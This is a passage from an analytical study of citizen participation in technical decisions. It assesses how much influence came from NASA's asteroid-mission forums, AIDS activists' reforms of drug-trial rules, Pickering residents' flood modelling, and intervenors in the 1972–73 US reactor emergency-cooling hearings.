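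The best evidence on either side comes from Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer. In *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that he and his colleagues already considered option B the most logical approach and that he expected the public to agree. He also says NASA had been struggling with the choice, and that public support, while not the deciding factor, was "maybe what pushed it over the threshold". Johnson did not make the decision, and he was looking back after eight years. Two champions of the forums wrote the article: an ECAST organiser and Jason Kessler, who ran the part of NASA that commissioned the forums. Kessler says the results were not among the formal criteria, although NASA's leaders asked for a summary.

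No independent researcher has settled whether the forums changed NASA's plans. Tomblin and colleagues left the question to future research. *Creatively interpreting policy to move science forward* (Torres and Fowler, 2022) draws on interviews with 12 people who had worked on the project, five of them at NASA, but it examines how staff got the forums approved. Other NASA supervisors did not answer the interview requests. The forums score 0 because NASA was going to pick one of the two options anyway, and there is no record that they led it to change a plan.

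Participants also considered a different question from the one Lightfoot faced. Their briefing material treated the two options as costing essentially the same, at less than $1.25 billion each. SpaceNews reported that in December he was weighing whether the extra technologies in option B were worth about $100 million more. Taxpayers might well have had views on that.

The forums also did not cover whether NASA should fly the mission at all, although scientists were divided on its merits that summer. Kessler's team wanted to limit discussion to how NASA should capture an asteroid and leave out why. One NASA employee told Torres and Fowler that such caution came from a worry that the public might ask for something "180 degrees different" from what the agency had already agreed with its political masters. The staff who wanted the forums won over senior managers in one-to-one meetings, approached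 the most likely opponents last, and announced the event quietly to avoid alarming the communications office. The wider asteroid programme ended in 2017, and by late 2022 NASA had held no more forums of this kind.

### When people take notice of a panel

EUROPTA, a European research project, compared 16 participatory procedures. Hennen (2012) summarises his analysis of them in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* He found that two factors were decisive in whether the results drew any response in political debate.

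One factor in whether people used a panel's results was the state of the debate. They were unlikely to use them if interest groups had already taken firm positions and a decision was imminent, and more likely to if the main actors were still uncommitted and looking for ideas. In the late 1990s, sustainable development was the main topic still open in this way.

The other was the organiser's standing. Academic institutions that ran panels on their own initiative, with no connection to the decision, got little response. Panels did better when the organiser had a defined advisory role, for instance to parliament, and when public involvement was already part of the political culture. Hennen's examples are the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands and, in particular, the Danish Board of Technology.

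Resonance means that politicians or others referred to the results or took up some of them. This is a much lower bar than a changed decision, and it could be met even if no score on the scale of effects rose above 0. Another analysis from the EUROPTA project, which Levidow cites, found that such exercises rarely had a demonstrable impact on political decisions.

The two factors still help to explain these cases. The Danish conference of 1987 had an official organiser and reported while parliament was debating the subject. GM Nation? had government backing, but campaigners and companies had taken fixed positions years before. NASA's forums had a formal agreement with the agency and an open choice between two options. Conditions are rarely more favourable, yet the forums had no visible influence, perhaps because participants wanted what many of the engineers wanted. A panel that agrees with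 the experts may reassure a hesitant manager, but its influence is almost impossible to detect. If the two forums had voted three to one for option A, NASA's choice would have been much better evidence of their influence.

### Hennen's defence of participatory technology assessment

Hennen works at a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe and admits that, as an insider, he may have blind spots. He replies to three criticisms, all of which apply to the cases above.

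Critics say that citizens' panels achieve nothing. Hennen concedes that their direct influence on decisions is usually minimal, but argues that independent scientific advice fares no better. Politicians also hear from parties, lobbyists, officials and the press, so it is often impossible to trace a decision to any one piece of advice. Independent advice also tends to make decisions more complicated, which politicians seldom want. Hennen would therefore judge panels by their resonance in debate. He adds that several of the critical case studies examined exercises without a clear public mandate, run by what one critic calls "participation entrepreneurs".

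The comparison with scientific advice is fair, but it is an odd defence because it could equally count against the advice. Judging panels by resonance also makes it too easy to declare success. A panel's report could be mentioned in every parliamentary debate on a subject without leading to the safer design that people had asked for. The point about mandates doesn't apply to NASA's forums, because they had a mandate.

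The second criticism is that governments use participation to win acceptance for what they already intend to do. Some critics dismissed the European Commission's promises of citizen involvement in the early 2000s as a "rhetoric of openness". Hennen agrees that practice fell well short of the promises, and that citizen involvement will remain subordinate to economic and innovation policy. He also accepts that an organiser can steer a panel through its design, members, topic or moderator. But he compares this to scientific fraud, which leads few people to conclude that peer review is worthless. He thinks rules of good practice and an organiser committed to independence can prevent most manipulation.

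His strongest evidence is a study of seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. In all seven, the participants' views differed from what the interested parties had expected. They wanted precaution and tight regulation, while representatives of science and industry wanted to open the way for innovation. If the aim was to manufacture consent, all seven panels failed. The study shows that panels can think for themselves, but not that anyone then did what they asked.

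Rules of good practice, even when everyone follows them, may also do little about a question that is too narrow from the start. Levidow describes a German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops in the early 1990s, funded by a ministry that was strongly promoting biotechnology. Its 50 or so participants were regulators, supporters and opponents of the crops, and people from farming and consumer organisations, rather than lay people. The environmental groups wanted to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds, but the organisers refused and limited the assessment to the consequences of the crops themselves. Critics could then justify a ban only with evidence of a risk, and a failure to show any benefit would have no bearing on regulation. The environmental groups eventually withdrew, partly because commenting on long expert reports took up so much of their time. One of their experts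 complained that the organisers could "destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people". The coordinator replied that anyone who presented a position as scientific had to accept the judgement of science on it.

The third criticism is that experts distort the views of lay people, so a panel's conclusions are no longer a lay view. Hennen thinks this rests on a romantic idea of lay views. People are lay people only in relation to experts, on whom they depend for most of the technology in their lives, and a lay view untouched by expertise would amount to "not having a clue". A panel is meant to find out what people think once they know something about the subject, which an opinion poll can't do. If members drop a naive or implausible idea along the way, the process is working. He accepts that a narrowly worded question can exclude some arguments, and that pressure to produce a presentable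 report can lead organisers to streamline the discussion. Europäische Akademie (2004) records the opposite concern among other specialists, that lay participation may weaken the scientific part of an assessment, along with doubts about whether so few people can represent everyone who did not take part.

Hennen argues persuasively that learning from experts is not in itself a distortion, but he offers no way to tell whether experts are informing participants or steering them. The NASA forums show why one is needed. All 24 people who mentioned the gravity tractor chose option B. They had learned about it that day from material that described option B as better for planetary defence, and they had already spent three hours on the danger from asteroids. Tomblin and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier sessions may have influenced the vote. They also checked whether presenting the mission as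 a step towards Mars had unduly influenced it, and concluded that it had not. A more direct test of the earlier sessions' influence would have been to hold the mission session first at half the tables and compare the votes.

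## AIDS activists and Ryedale flood residents in technical work

In two cases, people with a stake in a technical problem did some of the technical work themselves, whereas a citizens' panel gives its conclusions to someone else and has no further part in the work. In the United States in the late 1980s, these were people with AIDS and their allies, who wanted to change how researchers tested drugs. In Yorkshire 20 years later, they were people living in and around Pickering, a repeatedly flooded market town in the district of Ryedale.

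### Patients who wanted less delay

Most Americans diagnosed with AIDS in the mid-1980s died within two years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, usually expected proof that a drug helped patients live longer or stay healthier, which took years to collect. Until the FDA approved a promising drug, joining a trial was often the only legal way to get it.

These patients thought caution was killing them, whereas the public is often the more cautious side in a dispute about safety. Martin Delaney, a San Francisco activist, had once taken part in a trial of a drug that cured him but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of the side effects. According to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, Delaney thought he had got a fair deal, and he wanted patients to judge for themselves which risks were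 worth running.

That was a question of values, but the activists also wanted to change the trials, so they had to understand them. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes how they won researchers' respect. They learned the language of virology and statistics, and became recognised spokespeople for patients, whom researchers needed as volunteers. They also tied moral arguments to methodological ones, and took sides in existing disputes among scientists.

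Mark Harrington, a New York scriptwriter with no scientific training, began by listing the words he didn't understand. The list grew into a glossary for other members of ACT UP, the best-known AIDS protest group.

The activists' arguments about method drew on patients' knowledge of how trial volunteers behaved. In early trials of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, some participants had chemists analyse their capsules to find out whether they were getting the drug or a placebo. Some shared their pills, and others secretly took prohibited medicines. Activists could therefore argue for more humane rules on scientific grounds, because trials that gave desperate people good reason to cheat would produce poor data.

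Statisticians already disagreed about how strict a trial should be. Some favoured very similar patients under tight control, because this lets them detect a drug's effect with fewer people. Others preferred a mixture of patients like those who would eventually take the drug, even if the trial had to be larger. The activists supported the second group. At the 1989 international AIDS conference in Montreal, ACT UP handed out its own research agenda. Susan Ellenberg, a government statistician who worked on AIDS trials, found much of it sensible and invited activists to discuss trial design with her colleagues.

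That November, activists attended their first meeting of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a government-funded research network. "We were not given a warm welcome," Harrington (1993) recalled. After many months of struggle, they had a vote on every committee.

### The rules before and after

Between 1987 and 1992, the rules changed at every stage, from trial entry to drug approval. *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) traces the activists' part in these changes.

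| Question | Earlier rule or practice | Later rule or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who could enter a trial? | Researchers often excluded people with abnormal blood tests or previous treatment | In 1990, leading statisticians, including Ellenberg, recommended broad entry criteria |
| Which other drugs could participants take? | Many trials restricted them, and early AZT research ruled out drugs to prevent a deadly pneumonia | The same statisticians recommended letting participants take other medicines they needed |
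| Who could get an unapproved drug outside a trial? | From 1987, seriously ill patients, once there was some evidence that the drug worked | Under the "parallel track", patients who could not join a trial could get the drug while researchers were still testing whether it worked |
| What evidence did approval require? | Usually a benefit that patients would notice, such as longer survival | From December 1992, "accelerated approval" could rest on a laboratory measure reasonably likely to predict such a benefit, with further studies to follow |

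The evidence of influence is strongest for the parallel track. Jim Eigo of ACT UP proposed it, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the government institute responsible for most AIDS research, endorsed it publicly in June 1989. That autumn, the FDA let patients outside the trials have a new drug, ddI, two years before approving it. This counts as level 3 on the scale of effects because a government agency released a drug under a plan its critics had drawn up.

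The changes to trial methods count as level 2. Some statisticians had wanted looser entry rules anyway, but Epstein, an independent researcher, credits the activists with changing how biomedical researchers establish what works. The activists' contribution to accelerated approval is harder to judge, because drug companies and conservative opponents of regulation had also been pressing the FDA to move faster, for reasons that had little to do with AIDS.

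### Activists who became experts

The activists who mastered trial design grew apart from the rest of the movement. They were mostly white, well-educated gay men, and they spent more and more time with researchers. Other activists wanted to concentrate on problems such as access to basic care or the shortage of research on women with AIDS. Some members of ACT UP's New York branch proposed temporarily halting meetings with government officials. The treatment specialists objected, and early in 1992 several left to form the Treatment Action Group, whose membership was by invitation only.

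Critics of such arrangements warn of co-option, in which an institution admits its opponents and they gradually adopt its assumptions and stop opposing it. There was some sign of this in AIDS research, where activists who had once attacked the pursuit of clean data came to care a great deal about it. But they continued to speak out. Four years after that first meeting, Harrington wrote that many of the original criticisms "remain relevant" and that new problems demanded further changes to trials. He also thought that some of the activists' own victories, including the parallel track and accelerated approval, had created difficulties.

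A drug could improve a laboratory measure without helping the patient. The FDA had approved ddI in 1991 mainly because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In 1993, the Concorde trial cast doubt on that measure. It followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Some took AZT immediately, and others waited until they became ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but an estimated 92% of the people who received it were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited.

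In 1994 the Treatment Action Group asked the FDA not to grant accelerated approval to saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, and called for a very large trial instead. Its reason came from the Concorde trial, not from the people its members associated with. Any patient could understand not wanting to take a toxic drug that improves only a blood test. Other activists were furious, because people who had fought for faster access were now asking a regulator to slow down, which looked like co-option.

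The other activists had a better complaint about representation. The Treatment Action Group's members spoke as people with AIDS and their advocates, but most patients had no say in choosing them. A patient with no other treatment left might reasonably have preferred to gamble on saquinavir.

The FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in December 1995. From 1996, drug combinations that included protease inhibitors sharply reduced AIDS deaths, so delaying the whole class for several years could have led to many more deaths. Saquinavir itself offers weaker support for faster approval, because the body absorbed its original form poorly.

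### Building a flood model in Pickering

Pickering flooded in 1999, 2000, 2002 and 2007. In 2001 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, applied for permission to build flood defences along Pickering Beck, the stream that runs through the town. Residents objected that the defences would be ugly and would increase the risk to some properties, and that the agency had hardly consulted anyone. The agency withdrew the plan. Consultants then compared eight options, but the agency did no further work on defences because the proposed scheme cost too much under national cost-benefit rules (Nisbet, Thomas and Roe, 2020, *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*). The flood of June 2007 affected 85 properties and caused about £7 million of damage.

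By then a research project led by Sarah Whatmore, Stuart Lane and Neil Ward had chosen the district to try out a new way of working. The team advertised for local people interested in flooding and recruited eight. Residents and researchers called themselves the Ryedale Flood Research Group and held six main meetings between September 2007 and July 2008. In *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (2011), Landström, Whatmore and four colleagues describe the work, in which all six took part. The residents first wanted to be sure that the researchers had no formal connection with the Environment Agency.

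At the second meeting, residents corrected the agency's flood maps from memory. They then marked places where it might be possible to hold water back before it reached the town. Lane and his fellow modeller Nick Odoni had been preparing a detailed model of how rain moves through soil and over land, but it could not represent small dams. They had also written a simple program as a teaching aid. Over the next few months, they developed this program into the model the group used, and eventually dropped the detailed one.

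The new model simulated bunds, which are low embankments across a valley with an opening at the bottom for the stream. When the flow is too great for the opening, the excess water collects behind the bund and drains away later. The model contained a grid of ground heights for the land that drains into Pickering Beck. A user chose where to put a bund and how high to make it. The model then raised the ground at that point, filled the valley behind it with water, and calculated how much water the bund would hold and its rough cost. At the third meeting, the residents ran the model on laptops and tried different combinations.

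The residents knew things that were missing from the earlier studies. According to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *Making Space for People* (2008), those studies had rejected upstream storage partly because their models could represent only a large structure, which had been placed on a tributary that contributed little to the town's flooding. A resident pointed to another branch as the one "where all the water comes from". Others knew which farmland could be flooded for two or three days without much loss, and that a steam railway's route would limit where bunds could go.

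In May 2008, residents also helped settle a question about the data. Consultants' reports had cast doubt on the modellers' assumption about the size of the 2007 flood, and for a while the modellers lost confidence in their results. The residents knew that a farmer had altered the stretch of river used to estimate the flow, and this resolved the problem.

Most members of the group thought that a few small bunds could reduce flooding at fairly low cost, but they worried about what would happen if one failed and whether landowners would accept them. Delaying the water in one stream could also make its peak coincide with another stream's. The group recommended that the Environment Agency investigate storage further, and presented the model to about 200 visitors in the town in October 2008. The modellers had not yet validated it by conventional scientific standards.

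### From small bunds to one large one

In April 2009, the government began funding a pilot called Slowing the Flow, led by Forest Research, the Forestry Commission's research agency. Forest Research's early fact sheet, *Slowing the Flow in Pickering and Sinnington*, mentions the group's proposal for bunds above the town and describes work with Durham University to make it "safe, legal and affordable". Nisbet and colleagues, who worked on the scheme, write that a partnership formed to build on the group's research and then won the government funding.

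This puts the case at level 3. The authorities had a stalled plan for walls, and after the group's report they pursued upstream storage. The link is well documented, though others had already recommended similar measures. The Environment Agency's draft plan of 2007 had recommended looking for places to store floodwater, and an official review of that year's floods had called for more work with natural processes. The group contributed a specific proposal for Pickering when the government was looking for pilots. Pickering might well have got an upstream scheme without it, but probably later or in another form.

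The partnership also built something different from what the group had imagined. Standard hydraulic models showed that bunds alone would not work, because the river had cut too deep a channel for water to spread easily onto the surrounding land. Engineers would also have to restrict the flow in the channel. The district council agreed to spend £800,000 on two embankments. Mike Potter, a member of the Ryedale Flood Research Group, welcomed this as a major step but noted that it "doesn't yet protect the town". In 2011 the costs more than doubled and the plan went on hold (Royal Geographical Society, 2016). The final version, completed in 2015, was a single large bund with a clay core and cost about £2.7 million.

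The partnership supplemented it with smaller measures, including 167 leaky dams made of logs and 44 hectares of new woodland in two neighbouring catchments. In *Assessment of the Impact of Upstream Land Management Measures on Flood Flows*, Odoni and Lane (2010) used another model from the same research project to decide where such measures should go. The best sites were in the upper half of the Pickering Beck catchment. Badly placed dams could make flooding worse, because slowing one stream might make its peak coincide with another's. In a simulated repeat of the 2007 flood, different combinations of dams and streamside planting reduced the peak flow by 0.8 to 3 cubic metres per second.

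The group's other main finding had less effect. A second model, which used residents' photographs to estimate how much plants obstructed the water, suggested that vegetation and sediment in the rivers could add significantly to local flooding. The group wanted the authorities to assess any reduction in river maintenance as carefully as a new flood scheme. None of the seven types of measure in Slowing the Flow involved clearing the river channel.

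### How well the Pickering scheme works

The partners aimed to reduce the chance of flooding in Pickering from 25% to 4% or less in any year. *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* (Nisbet, Roe and colleagues, 2015) reports that modelling predicted this result. Engineers designed the large bund to achieve this reduction alone by holding 120,000 cubic metres of water. The woodland measures add only 8,000–9,000 cubic metres of storage in the same catchment, though this figure excludes their effect in slowing the water. The researchers could not model how all the measures would work together.

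Only a flood can test such a prediction, and a 4% yearly chance means one flood every 25 years on average, so a few years without one prove very little. After a near-flood in November 2012, before the bund existed, many residents thought the log dams and other early measures had saved the town, but an analysis of the river data was inconclusive.

On Boxing Day 2015, Pickering stayed dry while York, about 25 miles away, flooded, and newspapers and politicians celebrated the scheme. The Freshwater Habitats Trust's *'Working with nature' didn't save Pickering from the floods* (2016) argued instead that the town stayed dry because the moors above it had received much less rain than the rest of northern England.

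The partnership then compared the rainfall and river flows with those of earlier storms. It concluded that the measures had reduced the peak by 15–20% and kept water out of some homes and the museum (government press release, *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding*, 2016). It attributed about half of the reduction to the bund and half to the work on the land upstream.

Those figures are plausible for a moderate storm. The first half-dozen properties in Pickering flood when the flow reaches about 12 cubic metres per second, and more than 50 flood once it exceeds 15. If the flow would otherwise have peaked at 14, a reduction of 15–20% would have brought it to between 11.2 and 11.9, just low enough to keep the first few properties from flooding. But the partnership was assessing its own scheme, and had to estimate what the flow would have been without it. Its chairman, Jeremy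 Walker, said the storm had not fully tested the measures and that they would not prevent flooding after rainfall like that of 2007.

Evidence for the smaller measures remains thin generally. In other research on North Yorkshire's uplands, van Leeuwen (2021) monitored eight leaky dams for three years and wrote that a lack of robust measurements undermined confidence in such methods. Engineers can calculate how much water the large bund at Pickering can store, but it is also the part of the scheme that looks most like conventional flood defence.

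### Time, a seat and leverage

The Cumbrian sheep farmers also knew things that the experts had missed, so useful knowledge does not explain why these two groups had more success. Both groups had far more time with the specialists than the farmers did. The AIDS activists spent years learning about trials, and many treated it as full-time work because their lives or their friends' lives depended on it. The Pickering residents gave up evenings for about a year. The research grant covered the other costs, and the Ryedale Flood Research Group calculated the total cost at less than £110,000.

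The AIDS activists had votes on the committees that planned trials. The Ryedale residents had no vote in any flood authority, but they helped choose what the model would test. At that stage, this mattered more than a vote because earlier models had excluded the option the residents wanted to examine.

The activists had obvious leverage. In October 1988 they surrounded the FDA's headquarters in a large protest, and researchers could not run trials without patients' cooperation. The residents who joined the flood group had little power of their own. But earlier objections had helped to stop the walls, the authorities had no affordable alternative, and the government soon had money for a pilot. If the Environment Agency had already started building, the same model might not have influenced its decisions.

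## The American hearings on reactor emergency cooling, 1972–73

Unlike the AIDS activists and the Ryedale residents, who ended up working alongside specialists, the citizens' groups in the American reactor hearings of 1972–73 faced them as opponents. The groups took part as intervenors, outside parties admitted to a proceeding with rights such as filing evidence and questioning witnesses. They disputed a safety claim that nobody had tested in a full-size reactor.

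### The claim and the tests that cast doubt on it

American power reactors use water to carry heat away from the core. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the chain reaction stops. Emergency systems then have to flood the core with fresh water. The fuel sits in long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. When the cladding is very hot, it reacts with steam and becomes brittle. If the tubes shatter, water may no longer circulate between them. The safety claim was that the emergency water would reach the core before this happened.

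*Containing the Atom*, an official history (Walker, 1992), reports that by 1966 regulators at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had realised that the building around a reactor might not contain a molten core, so a great deal depended on the claim that emergency cooling would work. Congress had also told the AEC to promote nuclear power. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how this double role gradually damaged the agency's credibility on safety.

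In November and December 1970, an AEC contractor in Idaho ran four small tests. Its researchers electrically heated a simulated core nine inches long (a real one measured 144 inches), let the cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The tests showed that engineers could not rely on their methods of predicting what an emergency cooling system would do. They did not show that a real system would fail, because the test rig had only one cooling loop, whereas commercial plants had two to four, which gave the water more ways into the core. The large test reactor that might have settled the matter was years behind schedule.

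Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised a separate worry about the cladding. Manufacturers said it would withstand temperatures up to 2,700°F, but the Oak Ridge researchers found that it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F or 35 minutes at 1,950°F. It could also swell far more than industry tests had indicated, which might block the flow of water.

The AEC tried to keep all this quiet, but the Washington Post reported the Idaho tests in May 1971. In June, before its own task force had finished, the commission issued interim criteria. Manufacturers had to show by calculation that after a major pipe break the cladding would stay below 2,300°F, that it would cool before it became too brittle, and that no more than 1% of it would react with water or steam. They also had to assume that any emergency water injected during the blowdown, the first violent loss of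 coolant, would be wasted. The AEC expected that a few plants would have to cut their peak power by 2% to 8%.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in the Vietnam war and the arms race, attacked the criteria that autumn, arguing that the 2,300°F temperature limit was too high, the computer programs were inadequate and the wording was too vague to apply. Some government scientists privately had similar doubts. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that his staff were not convinced the limit would always prevent the cladding from becoming brittle.

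### A hearing with cross-examination

In November 1971 the commission announced a national hearing on whether to keep the interim criteria. The UCS was then opposing an operating licence for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, partly because of its emergency cooling. *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (McGowan, 1974) recounts that the licensing board ruled it no longer had to answer the cooling objections, because the UCS could raise them at the national hearing. The critics therefore lost a local forum where they might have delayed the plant. Pilgrim got its licence in September 1972, while the national hearing was still under way.

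The hearing opened on 27 January 1972. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, by a federal judge, Pratt, lists 11 full participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, three states, a Long Island environmental organisation and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about sixty citizens' groups. The UCS did the coalition's technical work. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, by two UCS members, Ford and Kendall (1974), describes the three men on the hearing board as AEC employees, although one was dean of engineering at the University of Virginia.

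The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) borrowed some of its procedure from the courts. Participants could question each other's witnesses and ask for the documents they relied on, and the AEC promised to base its decision on the hearing record. Nobody could subpoena witnesses or documents, but the AEC released internal memoranda, early drafts, its consultants' comments and more than a hundred pages of notes from the consultants' discussions with staff. The AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) puts the total released at well over 50,000 pages. The intervenors had more than 50 of the 122 hearing days to question other participants' witnesses. The transcript exceeded 22,000 pages, and the staff complained that much of it was "hostile questioning of adverse witnesses".

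The AEC staff presented 13 witnesses for its own position, as well as five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, a company that did safety research for the AEC. Several of the Oak Ridge and Aerojet witnesses disputed the staff's technical views, at least at first. The staff also put on record the views of two of its own members who largely rejected its original position. If the AEC had simply published a proposal and invited comments, outsiders might have seen only the position the staff had settled on.

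The board did not allow questions about the causes or likelihood of a pipe break, because the rule assumed that a break had occurred. That makes sense for a rule about cooling equipment, but people living near a plant would surely have wanted to know how likely a break was. The intervenors called the board's rulings on scope "prejudicial misconduct". Late in the hearing they asked for more witnesses, and the staff was ready to produce 13. By the staff's account, the intervenors dropped the request when the board insisted that they question the witnesses only on technical matters on which those witnesses had expressed a view.

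### Written questions to the safeguards committee

The intervenors particularly wanted to question the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of 15 outside experts who reviewed every application for a reactor licence. The committee refused to appear. In *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), its chairman, Siess, wrote that the public should receive the committee's advice only in written consensus reports. The commission accepted this but allowed written questions.

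The intervenors sent 86 questions, and the board allowed 18 of them, three with conditions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) answered 17 under oath. Several concerned whether the approved computer models were "conservative", meaning that any errors in them would be on the safe side:

- Do the models always overestimate the highest temperature the cladding would reach? No.
- Has anyone meaningfully measured how conservative they are? No.
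- Has anyone established confidence limits for them? The committee knew of none.
- Can anyone establish how conservative a model is overall without measuring the uncertainties in it? Not by formal calculation.

The committee also listed 13 features of the models that nobody had proved to be conservative, including their treatment of decay heat and of the flow from the broken pipe. One assumption was that water flow in the hottest part of the core would be 0.8 times the average. The committee agreed that this figure was arbitrary and said the true one might be higher or lower.

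Despite these admissions, the committee did not think that the reactors were unsafe. It repeatedly said that the models were good enough for the time being if engineers chose cautious values for the uncertain quantities. The intervenors had established that nobody had measured the safety margin and that the claim of a margin depended on expert judgement, but a reader who trusted the committee's judgement could still accept the claim.

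### What the commission changed

The commission issued its final rule in December 1973. It lowered the temperature limit, put a number on embrittlement and tightened some of the required calculations:

| Subject | Interim criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation at any one point | No figure, but the cladding had to cool before it became too brittle | At most 17% of the cladding's thickness |
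| Share of all the cladding that reacts with water or steam | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Shape of the core | Must still allow cooling | Same requirement, in more general words |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |
| Emergency water injected during the blowdown | Assumed lost | Assumed lost |
| Swelling and bursting of cladding | No explicit requirement | Calculations must include their effects |
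| Flow in the hottest part of the core (pressurised-water reactors) | 0.8 times the average | A more realistic calculation |

*The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) shows from the hearing documents that the new limits came mainly from further experiments at Oak Ridge. Researchers heated pieces of cladding in steam, plunged them into water, cut them into rings and slowly crushed the rings. At about 275°F, roughly the temperature of the water that would refill a reactor, a ring lost all its ductility (the ability to bend without breaking) once its brittle outer layers made up about 44% of the wall. The staff first proposed this as the limit, then switched to a measure that was easier to calculate, the share of the metal's thickness that a standard equation predicted would react with steam. A 17% limit on this measure was slightly stricter than the original 44%.

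The same tests explain the lower temperature limit. Rings heated to 2,400°F were far more brittle than rings heated to 2,200°F or less, even when the layer of apparently sound metal was just as thick, because hotter metal dissolves more oxygen. A limit on oxidation alone would not have accounted for this added brittleness.

The commissioners also had results from tests in which hot cladding survived sudden cooling. They found these reassuring but did not base the limits on them, because nobody knew all the stresses that fuel would face in a real accident. Instead, they required that the cladding stay ductile.

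### Who deserves the credit

The rule changed on all three points the UCS had complained about in 1971. The temperature limit came down, a numerical limit replaced the vague wording on embrittlement, and the models improved. But this doesn't show that the UCS or its coalition caused the changes. The Atomic Energy Commission staff attributed both new limits to the embrittlement experiments, and said a combined limit on temperature and oxidation had already been foreseen in the interim policy. The commissioners also noted broad agreement among manufacturers and utilities on how much oxidation to allow, so the intervenors had little need to force this limit on the industry.

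It is unclear whether the intervenors' questions led the staff to propose dropping the flow factor. The intervenors asked the safeguards committee whether the value of 0.8 was arbitrary, the committee said on 27 October 1972 that it was, and the staff proposed dropping the factor the following April. But the staff had signalled its main changes in testimony that same October, and judging by the exhibit numbers, this testimony appears to have entered the record before the committee's answers. If so, the written question came too late to cause the change. The intervenors' earlier questioning of witnesses and the staff's own dissenters may have contributed, but neither appears as a cause in the official explanation.

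The hearing as a whole reached level 2 on the scale of effects, because the staff used evidence from its record to revise the limits and models in the final rule. Most of the traceable credit for the temperature and oxidation limits belongs to the Oak Ridge researchers. The evidence securely supports only level 1 for the citizens' groups alone. The committee would not have given its sworn answers without the groups' questions.

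The intervenors probably had more influence than this. Oak Ridge had already sent its doubts to the AEC privately, and the commission had left the interim limits in place. The same doubts were harder to ignore in a public record on which the commission had promised to base its decision. But the AEC went on issuing new operating licences, despite the UCS's call to halt them until the cooling question was settled, which was what the intervenors most wanted.

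The new rule also changed calculations more directly than it changed equipment. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) endorsed the staff's proposal but urged designers to improve the cooling systems themselves, even in plants that met the limits. The committee wanted systems with so much spare capacity that nobody would need complex calculations to judge them, and it wanted less commercial secrecy around the technical evidence.

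### Cost, delay and the courts

A hearing on this scale was expensive for everyone, and the intervenors had no public funding, unlike the groups that later challenged Sweden's nuclear waste repository. In *Affidavit of Myron M. Cherry*, the intervenors' lawyer said that his clients in a related licence case, some of whom also took part in the cooling hearings, had donated their own time and money.

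Nearly two years passed between the opening of the hearing and the final rule, and reactors ran under the interim limits throughout. The manufacturers then had to submit new models, which the safeguards committee did not finish reviewing until November 1974. The delay postponed the stricter limits, although industry is usually the side that complains about delay.

In May 1973, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth asked a federal court to shut 20 operating reactors. They argued, mostly from the hearing record, that the AEC's own advisers almost unanimously doubted that meeting the interim criteria would ensure effective cooling. The other side produced affidavits saying that some of their quotations misrepresented the experts. Judge Pratt dismissed the case. He found that a shutdown could cause serious power shortages in areas including Chicago and New York, while any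 harm to the plaintiffs from continued operation was "purely speculative". He also held that the plaintiffs should have gone to the AEC first.

Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth, who had not taken part in the hearing, next asked the commission to shut the reactors or make them run at lower power. It refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal. In *Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Robinson (1975) noted that the law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not certainty, and that the vast majority of witnesses thought the interim criteria provided it. He also pointed out that if critical testimony were enough to force a shutdown, an agency could never consider raising its standards without putting every existing plant in doubt. This is a good argument against treating every expert's doubt as a reason to stop, though it also allowed the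 AEC to take its time.

In 1978 the Supreme Court made it harder for outsiders to insist on a hearing like this one. Vermont Yankee v. Natural Resources Defense Council concerned an AEC rule on the environmental effects of nuclear fuel and its waste. The agency had not allowed cross-examination, and an appeals court had overturned part of the rule because it found the procedure inadequate. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that courts cannot normally demand more procedure than the law requires when an agency makes a general rule, although the agency may choose to offer more. The AEC had described the cross-examination in the cooling hearing as discretionary and experimental. After 1978, outsiders who wanted the same rights in another rulemaking generally had to persuade the agency or Congress to grant them.

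### The limits after 1973

Later research supported parts of both sides' cases. Tests after the hearing confirmed that the 17% limit was adequate for new, undamaged cladding. Walker writes that the open questions about emergency cooling eventually turned out to be resolvable, and that the public debate had left out both the flaws in the Idaho tests and the cautious assumptions in the AEC's rules.

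Some of those assumptions turned out to be more cautious than necessary. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, considered several ways to relax the required models in light of new experiments. In 1988 the commission allowed companies to use realistic calculations instead, provided that they accounted for the uncertainty, but it kept the limits of 2,200°F and 17%. A speaker at a commission meeting in 2007 still referred to "the famed 2200, 17 percent values".

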